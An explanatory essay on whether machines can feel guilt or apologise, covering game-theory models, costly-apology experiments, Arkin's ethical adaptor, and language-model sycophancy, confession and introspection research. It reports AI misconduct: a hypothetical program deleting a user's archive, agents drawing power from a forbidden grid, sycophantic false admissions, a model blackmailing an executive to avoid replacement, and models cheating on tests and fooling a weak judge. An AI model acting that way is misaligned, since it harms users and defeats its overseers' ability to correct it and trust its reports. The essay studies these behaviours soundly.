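When any player could meet any other, non-social guilt displaced social guilt because it avoided the payoff lost to checking. Plain defectors then exploited the players who had stopped checking, and social guilt could return if it reduced payoffs only slightly. On a grid where each player had four neighbours, guilty players formed clusters that partly protected them from defectors. Social guilt survived there even with much larger payoff losses, and even non-social guilt sometimes lasted. Social guilt did best in networks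 where a few players had many connections. Cimpeanu and colleagues published the final version as *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2025). The simulations begin with guilt already present, so they show whether it can spread but not how it arises.

Unlike the guilt discussed so far, social guilt in these models depends on how the other player has behaved. If Ruth had once wiped some of Colin's files and never shown regret, Colin would still have wronged her by deleting the archive, and he could still feel guilty about it. A player with social guilt would feel no guilt in that case. Its guilt is closer to a policy of treating others as they treat you than to remorse.

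### What the models leave out

All of these models define guilt by what a player does. Rosenstock and O'Connor say that being guilt-prone is a strategy of behaviour, and Pereira and colleagues treat guilt as a strategy without any "subjective quale", or felt quality. The results would be the same whether the players had rich inner lives or none. The unfeeling Colin who makes amends would count as guilt-prone.

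The models therefore can't show that an answerable agent must be able to feel guilt. They suggest why a disposition to accept a loss to make up for one's wrongs could be useful, and in humans that disposition happens to involve a painful feeling. Rosenstock and O'Connor accept that an organism could behave in the same way without guilt, just as other animals manage to eat without the long necks that giraffes evolved to reach leaves. Engineers can build a guilt counter into a machine, but that doesn't settle whether something that works like guilt is enough for answerability.

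Paying a cost doesn't show remorse either. The honest player in the worked example will pay up to 20 points because he expects to earn more than that from the relationship. Colin could pay for the same reason, if he needed Ruth's help with his next grant application and didn't care about her recordings. His payment would be good evidence that he will leave her files alone for now, but weak evidence that he accepts he wronged her.

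### Do costly apologies seem more sincere?

People seem to treat cost as a sign of sincerity. In Ohtsubo and Watanabe's first experiment, 60 Japanese students imagined that a friend had returned a borrowed electronic dictionary a week late. They thought the friend's apology was more sincere if he also bought them lunch. The difference was 0.88 standard deviations, large by the usual standards of psychology. But lunch also benefits the person who gets it, so the students might have rated the apology as more sincere just because the lunch pleased them.

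The second experiment ruled out this explanation. The friend went to some trouble to apologise, such as changing a flight or missing a shift at work, but the victim gained nothing from it. Among 77 students, the difference was 1.04 standard deviations.

In the third experiment, 42 students believed that a partner had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them 200. They then received a handwritten apology, which had either been free to send or had cost the partner 500 yen, paid to the experimenter. Both versions read, "I am sorry but I had no choice." Students who thought their partner had paid rated the apology as more sincere. Seven of the 21 who received a free apology chose to send a complaint, compared with one of the 21 who received a costly one. The wording can't explain the difference, but the groups were small and there was no real partner.

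A follow-up study that is especially relevant to machines compared two versions of a story. In one, the wrongdoer waited outside the victim's workplace for an hour in order to apologise, and participants rated the apology at 4.67 out of 5. In the other, a train accident left him stranded for an hour, and the rating was 3.41. So the wrongdoer has to take on the hardship for the sake of the apology, and suffering alone isn't enough.

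Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues, in *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*, tested the idea in Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, and again found that costly apologies seemed more sincere. The evidence on forgiveness is less consistent. In another follow-up to the 2009 experiments, in which the harm was clearly unintended, cost made the apology seem more sincere but did not make people significantly more willing to forgive. Ohtsubo and Higuchi, in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, did not replicate this pattern. They found that costly apologies did promote forgiveness, though cost was more strongly linked to perceived sincerity.

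These experiments mostly asked people to imagine minor wrongs by friends. They measure whether an apology seems sincere, not whether it is. Someone who isn't sorry, but knows that people trust apologies that involve a sacrifice, can still make the sacrifice, and will do so if he expects to gain more than he gives up.

### What software can pay

A person who crosses town to apologise gives up an afternoon, but it is harder to say what a program gives up. *Checking Boxes for Making an Apology* describes a box-ticking task that measures the sacrifice in an apology and depends less on culture than asking whether someone would cancel a meeting. Ticking boxes is tedious, which makes it a sensible measure of effort in people, but a program could tick many boxes without being bored.

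In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, Rosenstock says of a chatbot today that "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry." She asks what, apart from real money, could count as a verifiable cost for an AI.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) let language models back their apologies with a sacrifice. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy could apologise and, if it did, take over some of the other's penalty points. Both then saw what the other had done and chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The table covers cases in which the first copy had defected against a cooperating partner. All four models apologised in all 30 of these trials, but they differed in how often they took over penalty points and in what followed.

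| Model | Paid apologies, out of 30 | Payer then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 60% | 3% |

Paying for an apology was a poor predictor of whether the models then cooperated. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after free apologies too, so their payments added little information. With Claude, both copies cooperated after 9 of 16 free apologies and only 3 of 14 paid ones, but these numbers are too small to conclude much from. The models also chose whether to pay, so the experiment can't show what effect paying had.

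The signalling account could still be right. A model that accepted the penalty lost no points it could have used later, and because the experiment ended after the next choice, it had no long relationship to protect. In the terms of the worked example, both *c* and the number of rounds left were close to zero.

The program on Ruth's server might have something real to lose. It deleted her archive to free up disk space, so it could give up some of its own space, or its permission to delete files. Ruth could check that it had done so, and the loss would make its goal harder to reach. If it always lost more space than it gained, deleting her files would no longer serve that goal.

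That might deter the program, but losing the space wouldn't necessarily be a signal. If the developers had written a rule that took away disk space after every complaint, the loss would be something that happened to the wrongdoer, like the hour at the station. To learn anything about the program's priorities, Ruth would need to know that it could have kept the space and gave it up because of what it had done to her. The signal also depends on a shared future. If the program keeps no record of Ruth between tasks, or its developers replace it next month, it is hard to see what it would be giving up the space to protect.

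The company that runs the program can give something up much more easily, because it has money, customers and a reputation. People judge apologies from organisations partly by their cost. Kobe University describes a 2019 study that extended Ohtsubo's findings from individuals to groups, such as companies that apologise for faulty products. If the company paid for specialists to recover Ruth's recordings, she could reasonably infer that it wanted to keep her as a customer. Because the company can retrain or restrict the program, she may also learn more about the program's future behaviour from the company's payment than from anything the program could give up.

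But this would be a signal about the company. The program could have the same tendency to delete archives, and only the company's precautions would protect her next one. The size of the payment matters too. If the company saves more by skipping safety tests than it pays customers like Ruth, it can keep apologising and paying indefinitely, like the Colin who defects in every round when *c* is less than 2.

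## Machines designed to register guilt or to apologise

The developers of the program that deleted Ruth's archive could make another such deletion less likely. They could add a number that goes up whenever the program destroys someone's work, and take away the program's permissions when the number gets too high. Or they could make each complaint count against similar actions in future. Engineers have built prototypes of both kinds, and called the first guilt and the second apology.

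### The ethical adaptor

Arkin and Ulam (2009) presented a prototype for military robots, designed to register guilt, in *An ethical adaptor*. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had a US Army grant to work out how armed robots could keep to the laws of war. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) explains the design in more detail.

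Their robot has one safeguard that works before it fires and another that works afterwards. The first, the "ethical governor", checks each proposed attack against a list of prohibitions and blocks any that breaks one. In one test, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The second, the "ethical adaptor", deals with attacks that the governor allowed but that turned out worse than the robot had predicted.

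Before firing, the robot estimates the casualties among noncombatants and friendly forces, and the damage to civilian buildings. Afterwards it uses its sensors and reports from people on the ground to estimate what actually happened. For each type of damage *i*, the adaptor adds guilt if

*d*ᵢ − *d̂*ᵢ > *t*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the damage observed, *d̂*ᵢ is the damage predicted, and *t*ᵢ is the margin of error the designers allow. If they allow no margin for noncombatant casualties, one unexpected casualty is enough to raise the guilt value. Criticism from human operators can also raise it.

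To decide how much guilt to add, Arkin and his co-authors adapted a psychological model that Smits and De Boeck published in 2003. It predicts whether a person will feel guilty in a given situation:

logit(*P*ᵢⱼ) = *a*ⱼ(*β*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ)

*P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that person *i* feels guilty in situation *j*, and its logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln[*P*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *P*ᵢⱼ)]. *β*ⱼ is the situation's power to make people feel guilty, *θ*ᵢ is the person's guilt threshold, and *a*ⱼ is a weight for the situation. When the situation's power equals the person's threshold, the probability is 50%. The power is itself a weighted sum of components:

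*β*ⱼ = Σₖ *σ*ₖ*β*ⱼₖ + *τ*

*σ*ₖ is the weight of component *k*, and *τ* is an adjustment, which in the robot's case comes from operator input.

The adaptor uses the right-hand side of the first equation to calculate an amount of guilt instead of a probability:

Guiltᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ(*β*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ)

The components also differ. Smits and De Boeck described guilt in terms of feeling responsible, judging that one has broken a norm, thinking worse of oneself, worrying about the act and wanting to make restitution. The robot's components are friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, and the amounts by which noncombatant casualties and structural damage exceeded what the target's military importance allowed. The formula looks like a model of human guilt, but it no longer includes how a person sees what he has done.

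### Two strikes in a simulation

In the main test scenario, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two areas where it has permission to attack. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. Its maximum guilt value is 100. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no noncombatant casualties and no excessive structural damage. Ground forces then discover that two noncombatants died, and the helicopter detects that a nearby civilian building is badly damaged.

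| Component | Weight | Amount | Guilt added (weight × amount × 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target allowed | 50 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target allowed | 25 | 1 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

The 0.75 is *a*ⱼ, which depends on the mission's importance. The "1" in the third and fourth rows means the robot underestimated the damage by one step on a rough scale. The calculation leaves out *θ* and *τ*, which amounts to setting both to zero.

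Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. The 57.75 points exceed the threshold for guided bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. The robot continues its patrol and attacks a second target with Hellfire missiles. There are again more noncombatant casualties than it predicted, the guilt value reaches the maximum, and the adaptor switches off every weapon. The rule for this last step is

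`IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ø`

Once the guilt value passes the maximum, no lethal response counts as ethical. The robot can stay in the field, but only for work such as reconnaissance.

The guilt value can't fall during the mission, and only an operator's override or a review afterwards can restore the robot's weapons. Arkin and colleagues wanted bad or uncertain results to make the robot steadily less destructive. This is sensible for a weapon, but people can usually relieve their guilt by making amends. In another model they considered, a guilty person avoids whoever he has offended until he has a chance to repair the harm, and then seeks contact again. They chose Smits and De Boeck's model instead, partly because it had a threshold like the one they wanted.

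The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest comes from the robot's failure to predict the damage. If it had predicted all of the damage and the governor had still allowed the attack, its self-assessment would have added no guilt, because nothing would have turned out worse than expected. Arkin and colleagues intended guilt to result only from unintended effects, which makes it more like the agent-regret of Williams's truck driver than like guilt about a deliberate wrong. Colin knew exactly what he was deleting, so an adaptor that compared his prediction with the result would have added no guilt, and only Ruth's complaint could have raised the value.

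The robot's guilt also depends on the mission's importance. On a high-priority mission *a*ⱼ is 0.5, so the same strike would add 38.5 points. Two such strikes would add up to 77, still short of the maximum, while on the medium-priority mission they would add up to 115.5 and exceed it. Two of the components already allow for the importance of the target, so importance can reduce the robot's guilt twice. One could defend the lower score on the grounds that more harm is acceptable when more is at stake, but a pilot might believe that such deaths were justified and still feel remorse for the people he killed.

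### What Arkin built and what he claimed

Arkin's team ran these tests in MissionLab, a simulator for autonomous robots. They chose the weights and other figures arbitrarily, as placeholders. Their design includes a step after the mission that could turn what went wrong into new prohibitions, but they had not yet implemented it. Arkin (2009) called the guilt mechanism a proof-of-concept demonstration in his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*. Communications of the ACM reported that the grant for the whole project was $300,000 over three years, and quoted Arkin as saying that he didn't know whether the Defense Department would use his system.

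The simulation shows that the adaptor can follow its rules in a scenario its designers wrote, but not that it would save lives. That would require a real robot to find out quickly and accurately whom it had hurt, an ability the team acknowledged they were assuming.

They explained in a footnote that "guilt" refers to the value of a variable, and that they didn't mean the robot experiences guilt as a human might. Their claim about compassion is much less convincing. They had no good model of compassion to build in, but they argued that a robot which strictly follows the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion" for civilians and the wounded, because those laws already require it. Any compassion here belongs to the people who wrote the laws. The robot can comply without it, just as a landlord who returns a deposit because the law requires it may not care about his tenant at all.

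As part of the project, Arkin's group surveyed roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and the public. Of those who replied, 49% thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, 59% thought sympathy would be, and 75% were against anger. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who already had a positive attitude to robots, so these figures may not reflect the views of the wider public.

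In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin proposed adding remorse, compassion and empathy to robots that look after children or elderly people, though he worried that artificial emotions encourage people to become attached to machines. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a later project on how robots could reconcile the different answers that rival ethical frameworks give.

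### Apology as a change in behaviour

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a machine must be able to do in order to apologise. The machine would have to identify how its behaviour went against what the user needed, explain why it behaved that way, and adapt its future behaviour. If nobody told it about the failure, it would first have to detect the failure itself.

The program on Ruth's server might detect that it had deleted files it had been told to keep, trace her loss to the deletion, explain that it had given free space too much weight, and reduce that weight. It could have sent her the same three sentences without doing any of this.

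Harland and colleagues also think that an offender must be a suitable party to take the blame. It must have caused the harm, and it must understand and control what it does. They mention that an apologiser expresses self-reproach, but they don't include a capacity for it in their list of capabilities. After consulting a large literature on the subject, they concluded that they couldn't say precisely what counts as regret in an apology.

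Several of them had already built an apologising system in 2023, for a scenario involving a household cleaning robot. The system learned from experience. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such an agent, a program tries different actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties for the results, and comes to favour the actions that score well. The 2023 system linked a bad result to the behaviour that led to it and increased the penalty, which made the behaviour less likely in future without ruling it out.

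Suppose Ruth's program earns 10 points for freeing a certain amount of disk space and loses 4 for deleting a colleague's files. Deleting the files would leave it 6 points ahead, so it deletes them. After Ruth complains, the system triples the penalty to 12. Deleting her files would now leave the program 2 points worse off, so it looks for space elsewhere. But if the server is about to fail and the space is worth 20 points, it will delete them again.

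For a cleaning robot, this flexibility is mostly an advantage. Someone who complains that the vacuum cleaner woke them probably doesn't want it to stay silent for ever. But it suits Ruth's case poorly. She wants the program to accept that the archive isn't its to delete, and the system has only increased the penalty for deleting it. This is close to Helmreich's worry about a Colin who thinks it acceptable to destroy her work as long as he pays for it.

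Harland and colleagues also report that when a user's requirements were especially complicated, the system could sometimes only repeat an apology explaining that it couldn't do what the user wanted. Suppose someone wants a clean floor every morning and no noise before noon. A human cleaner who couldn't manage both would ask which mattered more. Harland and colleagues think a good apology needs this sort of dialogue, in which the answer affects what the offender does next.

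The 2023 system was tested on simulated users. Such a test can show whether a program adjusts to a preference that programmers have specified, but real users may be inconsistent or may not know what they are complaining about. The test also doesn't show whether a real user would accept the result as an apology.

### Apologies without the machinery

Such designs are rare. Harland and colleagues reviewed research from 2020 to 2023 and found 85 works that dealt directly with apologies by AI systems. Sixty-six were experiments with people and only two were technical works, one of them the 2023 system. The experiments mostly examined how people received an apology for a mistake the researchers had planned. A robot can take part in such an experiment without being able to detect a fault, trace its cause or behave differently afterwards.

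Fratczak and colleagues programmed an industrial robot to ask the person working with it, after an accident, whether they were okay, and to work more slowly from then on if the person said no. Every participant said yes, so the robot never slowed down. Harland and colleagues found no experiment with people that directly tested whether it matters if a machine keeps the promises in its apology. They call a promise to improve empty if the machine has no way of improving.

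Repair is more common. Among the collected examples, robots replaced food that they had dropped, or picked up the right object after handing over the wrong one. Many other systems only invited the user to try again, which leaves the repair to the person who suffered the mistake. None of this requires anything like guilt, since a programmer can write a rule to replace a dropped meal. So a machine's offer of repair is even weaker evidence of guilt than a person's.

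### Language models with simulated cortisol

*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes simulated agents, each controlled by a language model, that use electrical power and can take more of it from a grid that is off limits to them. In one version, taking power from the grid raises a level of simulated cortisol, a stress hormone, which represents guilt. The language model can also talk about this guilt.

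The agents with cortisol still tapped the grid under pressure, but some tried to repair the harm afterwards. One wrote that it felt "immense guilt" and invited the others to discuss compensation instead of tapping the grid again. Another tried to give the others some of its own power, but the transfer failed because it was in the wrong location. Agents without cortisol made no such attempts.

This comes closer to guilt than the ethical adaptor does, because the agents offered something to others whom they had harmed. But the individual turns are illustrations, and they don't show how often agents made amends or later went back to the grid. The wording is also odd, because both agents wrote that their cortisol was driving them to put things right. A guilty person would be more likely to talk about what he had done and whom he had hurt. One agent did mention the harm it had caused, but only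 after its cortisol. The model had probably received the cortisol level as information and was writing what would fit a guilty character.

Harland and colleagues discuss a related concern from Porra and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that an AI system lies if it refers to a physiological state of its own, and that doing so trivialises an important part of human communication. "Lies" may be too strong for a program that may have no beliefs about its own state. But a user who read that an agent felt immense guilt would get a false impression if a number had merely gone up.

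These agents' later behavior would be better evidence than their descriptions of themselves. For instance, researchers could count how often an agent taps the grid again after professing guilt, and compare that with the count for an agent whose cortisol level rises but which never talks about guilt. Even this evidence would have limits. Ufeoshi and colleagues, who compared models' apologies with their later choices, state that their experiments don't establish whether a model experiences remorse.

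### Guilt or a safety cut-off

A sceptic could say that "guilt" is just a flattering name for a cut-off switch. A lift also measures its load, compares it with a limit and doesn't move if it is overloaded. If a programmer renamed the adaptor's variable "damage total", the robot would behave the same way.

It is more useful to look at which parts of guilt each design has than just to change the name. A new name alone settles little, because Colin's guilt would still hurt whatever anyone called it.

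| Part of guilt | Ethical adaptor | 2023 apology system | Agents with simulated cortisol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a wrong | Unexpected damage, or criticism | Links a bad result to earlier behaviour | Use of a forbidden grid |
| Changing conduct | Removes weapons | Raises a penalty | Turns to cooperation in the examples |
| Prompting repair | No | Apologises and adjusts | Offers power to others |
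| Pain | None, by the designers' account | No evidence | Only described in words |
| Concern for the victim | Counts casualties | Adjusts to the user's requirements | Mentions harm to others |

Some philosophers speak of functional guilt, a state that plays guilt's role in detecting wrongs, changing conduct and prompting repair, whether or not the agent feels anything. The ethical adaptor lacks even functional guilt, because it never leads the robot to do anything for the people it has harmed. It also detects only some wrongs, by adding up damage. The sceptic is therefore right about the adaptor. Its designers could agree without giving up much, since they claimed only that the variable could change what the robot does. The other two designs are harder to dismiss as cut-offs, because both respond to a harm by doing something other than stopping.

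Concern is harder to build than the first three parts. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* uses Arkin's architecture as an example of limited autonomy, and argues that full moral autonomy would need a motivational component. The adaptor can take away the robot's bombs, but nothing in the design makes the robot care whether it keeps them or whether the people below survive. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose that a robot's morality should grow out of values that arise from its own body and its dealings with others. Such values might give the robot concerns of its own, but a robot that cared about its battery or joints would not thereby care about the people it could hurt.

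The override also shows that Arkin expected operators to answer for the robot's attacks, however high its guilt value. They can override the adaptor's restriction if they explicitly accept responsibility and submit to an external review. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that when the robot refuses to attack a target, two people have to sign off before it can fire, and military lawyers receive a message about it.

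## What lies behind a language model's apology

The machines in the last section apologised because engineers had built an apology into them. A language model needs no such component to apologise. If a language model controls the program on Ruth's server, it could have produced "That was wrong, and I am sorry" without anyone planning for it.

### How a model learns to apologise

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing, a stage called pretraining. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain why pretraining would teach a model something about emotions. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model predicts the customer's next words better if it represents his mood. The same reasoning applies to apologies. Novels,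 emails and online forums are full of people who have been caught doing something wrong, and a model that predicts what they write next has to learn when people apologise and how they word it.

At this stage the model can continue the text of someone who refuses to apologise as easily as that of someone who is sorry. Then, in post-training, developers teach it to write as one character, a helpful assistant. They usually train it on example conversations, then have people compare pairs of replies and train it to produce more of the kind people prefer. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character in a novel the model is writing. Developers can't specify what this character should do in every situation, so the model falls back on what it learned about people. A polite, helpful person who hears that they have deleted someone's work will usually apologise.

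Training on human preferences probably adds to a model's tendency to apologise. Someone comparing two replies to an angry customer may choose the apology without checking whether the customer was right. If enough people do this, the model learns to apologise whether or not it made a mistake.

But preference training can't be the whole explanation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from different stages of training by asking multiple-choice questions and then replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models that had only been pretrained mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model measured gave up correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. In the Tülu-3 family, models did this most after training on example conversations, and less after preference training. In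 the OLMo-2 family, they did it more after each stage of post-training. So the tendency to back down comes from post-training, but its strength depends on how each developer does that training.

### Apologies without a mistake

If a model's apologies were a reliable sign of fault, it would apologise much more often when it was wrong than when it was right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues challenged models that had given correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

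If a model apologises for nearly all its answers, right or wrong, a user can learn almost nothing from an apology about whether the answer was wrong. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and apologises for 98% of its correct answers and all 20 of its wrong ones. It makes about 98 apologies, 20 of them for real mistakes. The chance that an answer was wrong is 20% before the apology and 20.3% after it.

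Sofroniew and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model than Claude 1.3, rarely showed serious sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in the tests they used. But one of their examples suggests that the tendency hasn't disappeared. They gave the model a message complaining that its last response had been completely unhelpful, although the prompt contained no earlier response. The model thanked the user for being direct and added, "You're right to call that out". It then began a sentence with "if my response", so it may have been admitting a fault only conditionally.

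A model can also apologise without changing its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small models' answers without giving a reason, and recorded the wording of their replies and their final answers. For two of the models, the wording was a poor guide to whether the answer had changed. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. Qwen3-4B never conceded in words while keeping a correct answer, yet it abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers.

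It doesn't follow that models should always stand firm. When Qwen3-4B had up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers. Lee gives a simple formula for whether a challenge helps overall. If *a* is the share of answers that were correct at first, *c* is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and *k* is the share of correct answers it abandons, then accuracy changes by

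(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Qwen3-4B initially answered 66% of the questions correctly. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 percentage points. A challenge raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* is the share of right answers abandoned. Here that threshold is about 76%. A baseless accusation is more likely to lower the accuracy of a model that is nearly always right, because such a model has more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct.

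Most of the benefit depended on giving the model room to reason. When it had only 96 tokens, it corrected just 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy didn't improve. Yao and colleagues gave their models no room to reason, because they looked only at the first letter the model would give. Naming an alternative was especially effective at changing that letter. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", or named some other wrong option, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The OLMo-2 models switched even on all the answers they had held most firmly. The models might have done better if they had been able to reason first.

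This makes an admission least useful to Ruth when she most needs it. If she sees that the archive is gone and asks the program whether it deleted the files, a "yes" might only be a response to her suspicion. She doesn't need the program to tell her if she has already checked the server's logs.

Developers can try to train a model to apologise only when it should. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), by Wei Chen and colleagues, includes a template for this. If a user doubts a correct answer, the model explains it again and says it is sure. If the answer was wrong, the model explains the correct one and apologises for its mistake. However, both replies begin "Sorry for any ambiguity", so the model learns to admit fault only for real mistakes but to say sorry either way. The method also requires someone to know which answers were wrong, which is easier with quiz questions than with a week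 of unsupervised work on a server.

Cruder methods can make a model keep its wrong answers as well as its correct ones. Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B to make it keep its answers, and read the new answers without letting it reason. It stopped abandoning correct answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. An assistant altered this way would never apologise for a mistake it hadn't made, but it would also hardly ever admit a real one.

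### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after giving its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and mentions anything it was unsure about.

During training, the model receives one score for its answer and another based only on the honesty of its confession. Admitting that it cheated raises the second score without lowering the first. The OpenAI researchers Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu, Jeremy Chen and Manas Joglekar, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning himself in and still keep what he gained from the crime.

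In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it listed the sentence-length instruction and wrote that it had not complied.

In OpenAI's tests, which were designed to make the model misbehave, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed may be higher. If the model had misbehaved in half the cases, it would be about 9%. OpenAI found that most failures to confess happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake.

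In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool to grade both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to trick the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth and pointing to the evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince the judge.

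Confessions may not stay honest as models become more capable. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a more capable model could predict which false statements would go undetected. If the model reports that an answer is fine, checking the report could be as hard as checking the answer. OpenAI says its results are only initial evidence, because it trained the model with relatively little computation and data.

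OpenAI deliberately attached no penalty to confessions, but they don't have the usual weakness of an apology made without penalty. The model is rewarded only if the judge rates its report as accurate, so it has no reason to admit to things it didn't do. The 2023 models had no such incentive to be accurate.

A confession is still much less than an apology. Developers can use it to find out what went wrong, which covers the factual part of Smith's list. But it includes no regret, offer of repair or commitment to do better, and it goes to whoever requests the report rather than to the person harmed. OpenAI says that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior". Colin would be doing something similar if he admitted everything to the head of the group but kept the disk space and never spoke to Ruth.

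### Can a model report its own state?

Suppose the program had also written, "I feel terrible about this." A language model could write that sentence because people in its position usually do, so the words alone don't show that it has detected anything in itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) avoids this problem by adding something to the model's internal state and asking whether the model notices.

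A model processes text by calculating large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters, subtracted those for a comparison text, and treated the difference as a pattern for "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied, "I notice what appears to be an injected thought", and linked it to loudness or shouting. It hadn't yet written anything from which it could have inferred the injected pattern.

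Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, managed this about 20% of the time when he injected the pattern at the right strength and in the right place. He stresses that the models usually failed. He could confirm only that the model had detected the pattern and named it correctly, and it may have made up other details, such as its description of the thought as "overly intense". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar task, in which the researchers tell the model that they will inject a thought in half of the trials. A model that always reported one would therefore be wrong half the time.

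Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The model's description of its state must be accurate and must depend on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The model must not infer the state from its own earlier output. It must also represent that it is in the state, rather than just output a word that the state makes more likely. He found only indirect evidence for this last condition.

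"I deleted the archive" can be a good admission without meeting these conditions. The program could learn about the deletion from the server's logs, much as Colin might check his own command history. But if the program wrote "I feel terrible" only because it had read about the deletion and predicted what a guilty person would write, it would not be reporting a feeling, even if it had one.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a dispute over blame. He put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. When a person says "I didn't mean to", we hope he is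 also drawing on his earlier state of mind. However, the experiment also shows how easily the model could be wrong about its intentions, since it took responsibility for a word that Lindsey had planted.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for representations of particular emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, including "guilty", "remorseful" and "sorry", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, without using the word itself. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations across that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They called the resulting pattern an emotion vector.

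The "guilty" vector makes words such as "guilt", "conscience" and "blamed" more likely. The researchers tested it on a message from someone who had forgotten their mother's birthday and gone to a party instead. The message didn't mention guilt, but the model's activations resembled the "guilty" vector.

In that case the guilty person was the user, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use the vector to detect remorse in the model. The same patterns appear whether an emotion belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. The researchers found different patterns for the speaker's emotions and the other party's, but no separate set for the assistant. If the "guilty" vector were active while the program wrote to Ruth, this would show that the idea of guilt was shaping its message, but not that the program felt remorse, since a novelist writing a murderer's confession also has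 guilt in mind.

The researchers then changed how strongly the vectors were active. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of trials. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and fell to 0% when they strengthened "calm". In another test, the model was given a coding task whose tests it couldn't pass honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it.

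These patterns affect what the model does as well as how it sounds. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern could make the model cheat without any visible desperation in its text. If the text can be calm while that pattern is causing the behaviour, a contrite apology is weak evidence of what causes the model's next action.

These results concern desperation and calm, so a functional account of guilt would need a test of guilt itself. Researchers could let a model delete a user's files in a test, suppress the "guilty" vector, and see whether the model was less likely to admit the deletion or try to recover the files. If it was, the vector would play part of guilt's role in prompting repair. If the model offered to recover the files just as often but used fewer words like "ashamed", the vector would mostly affect its style.

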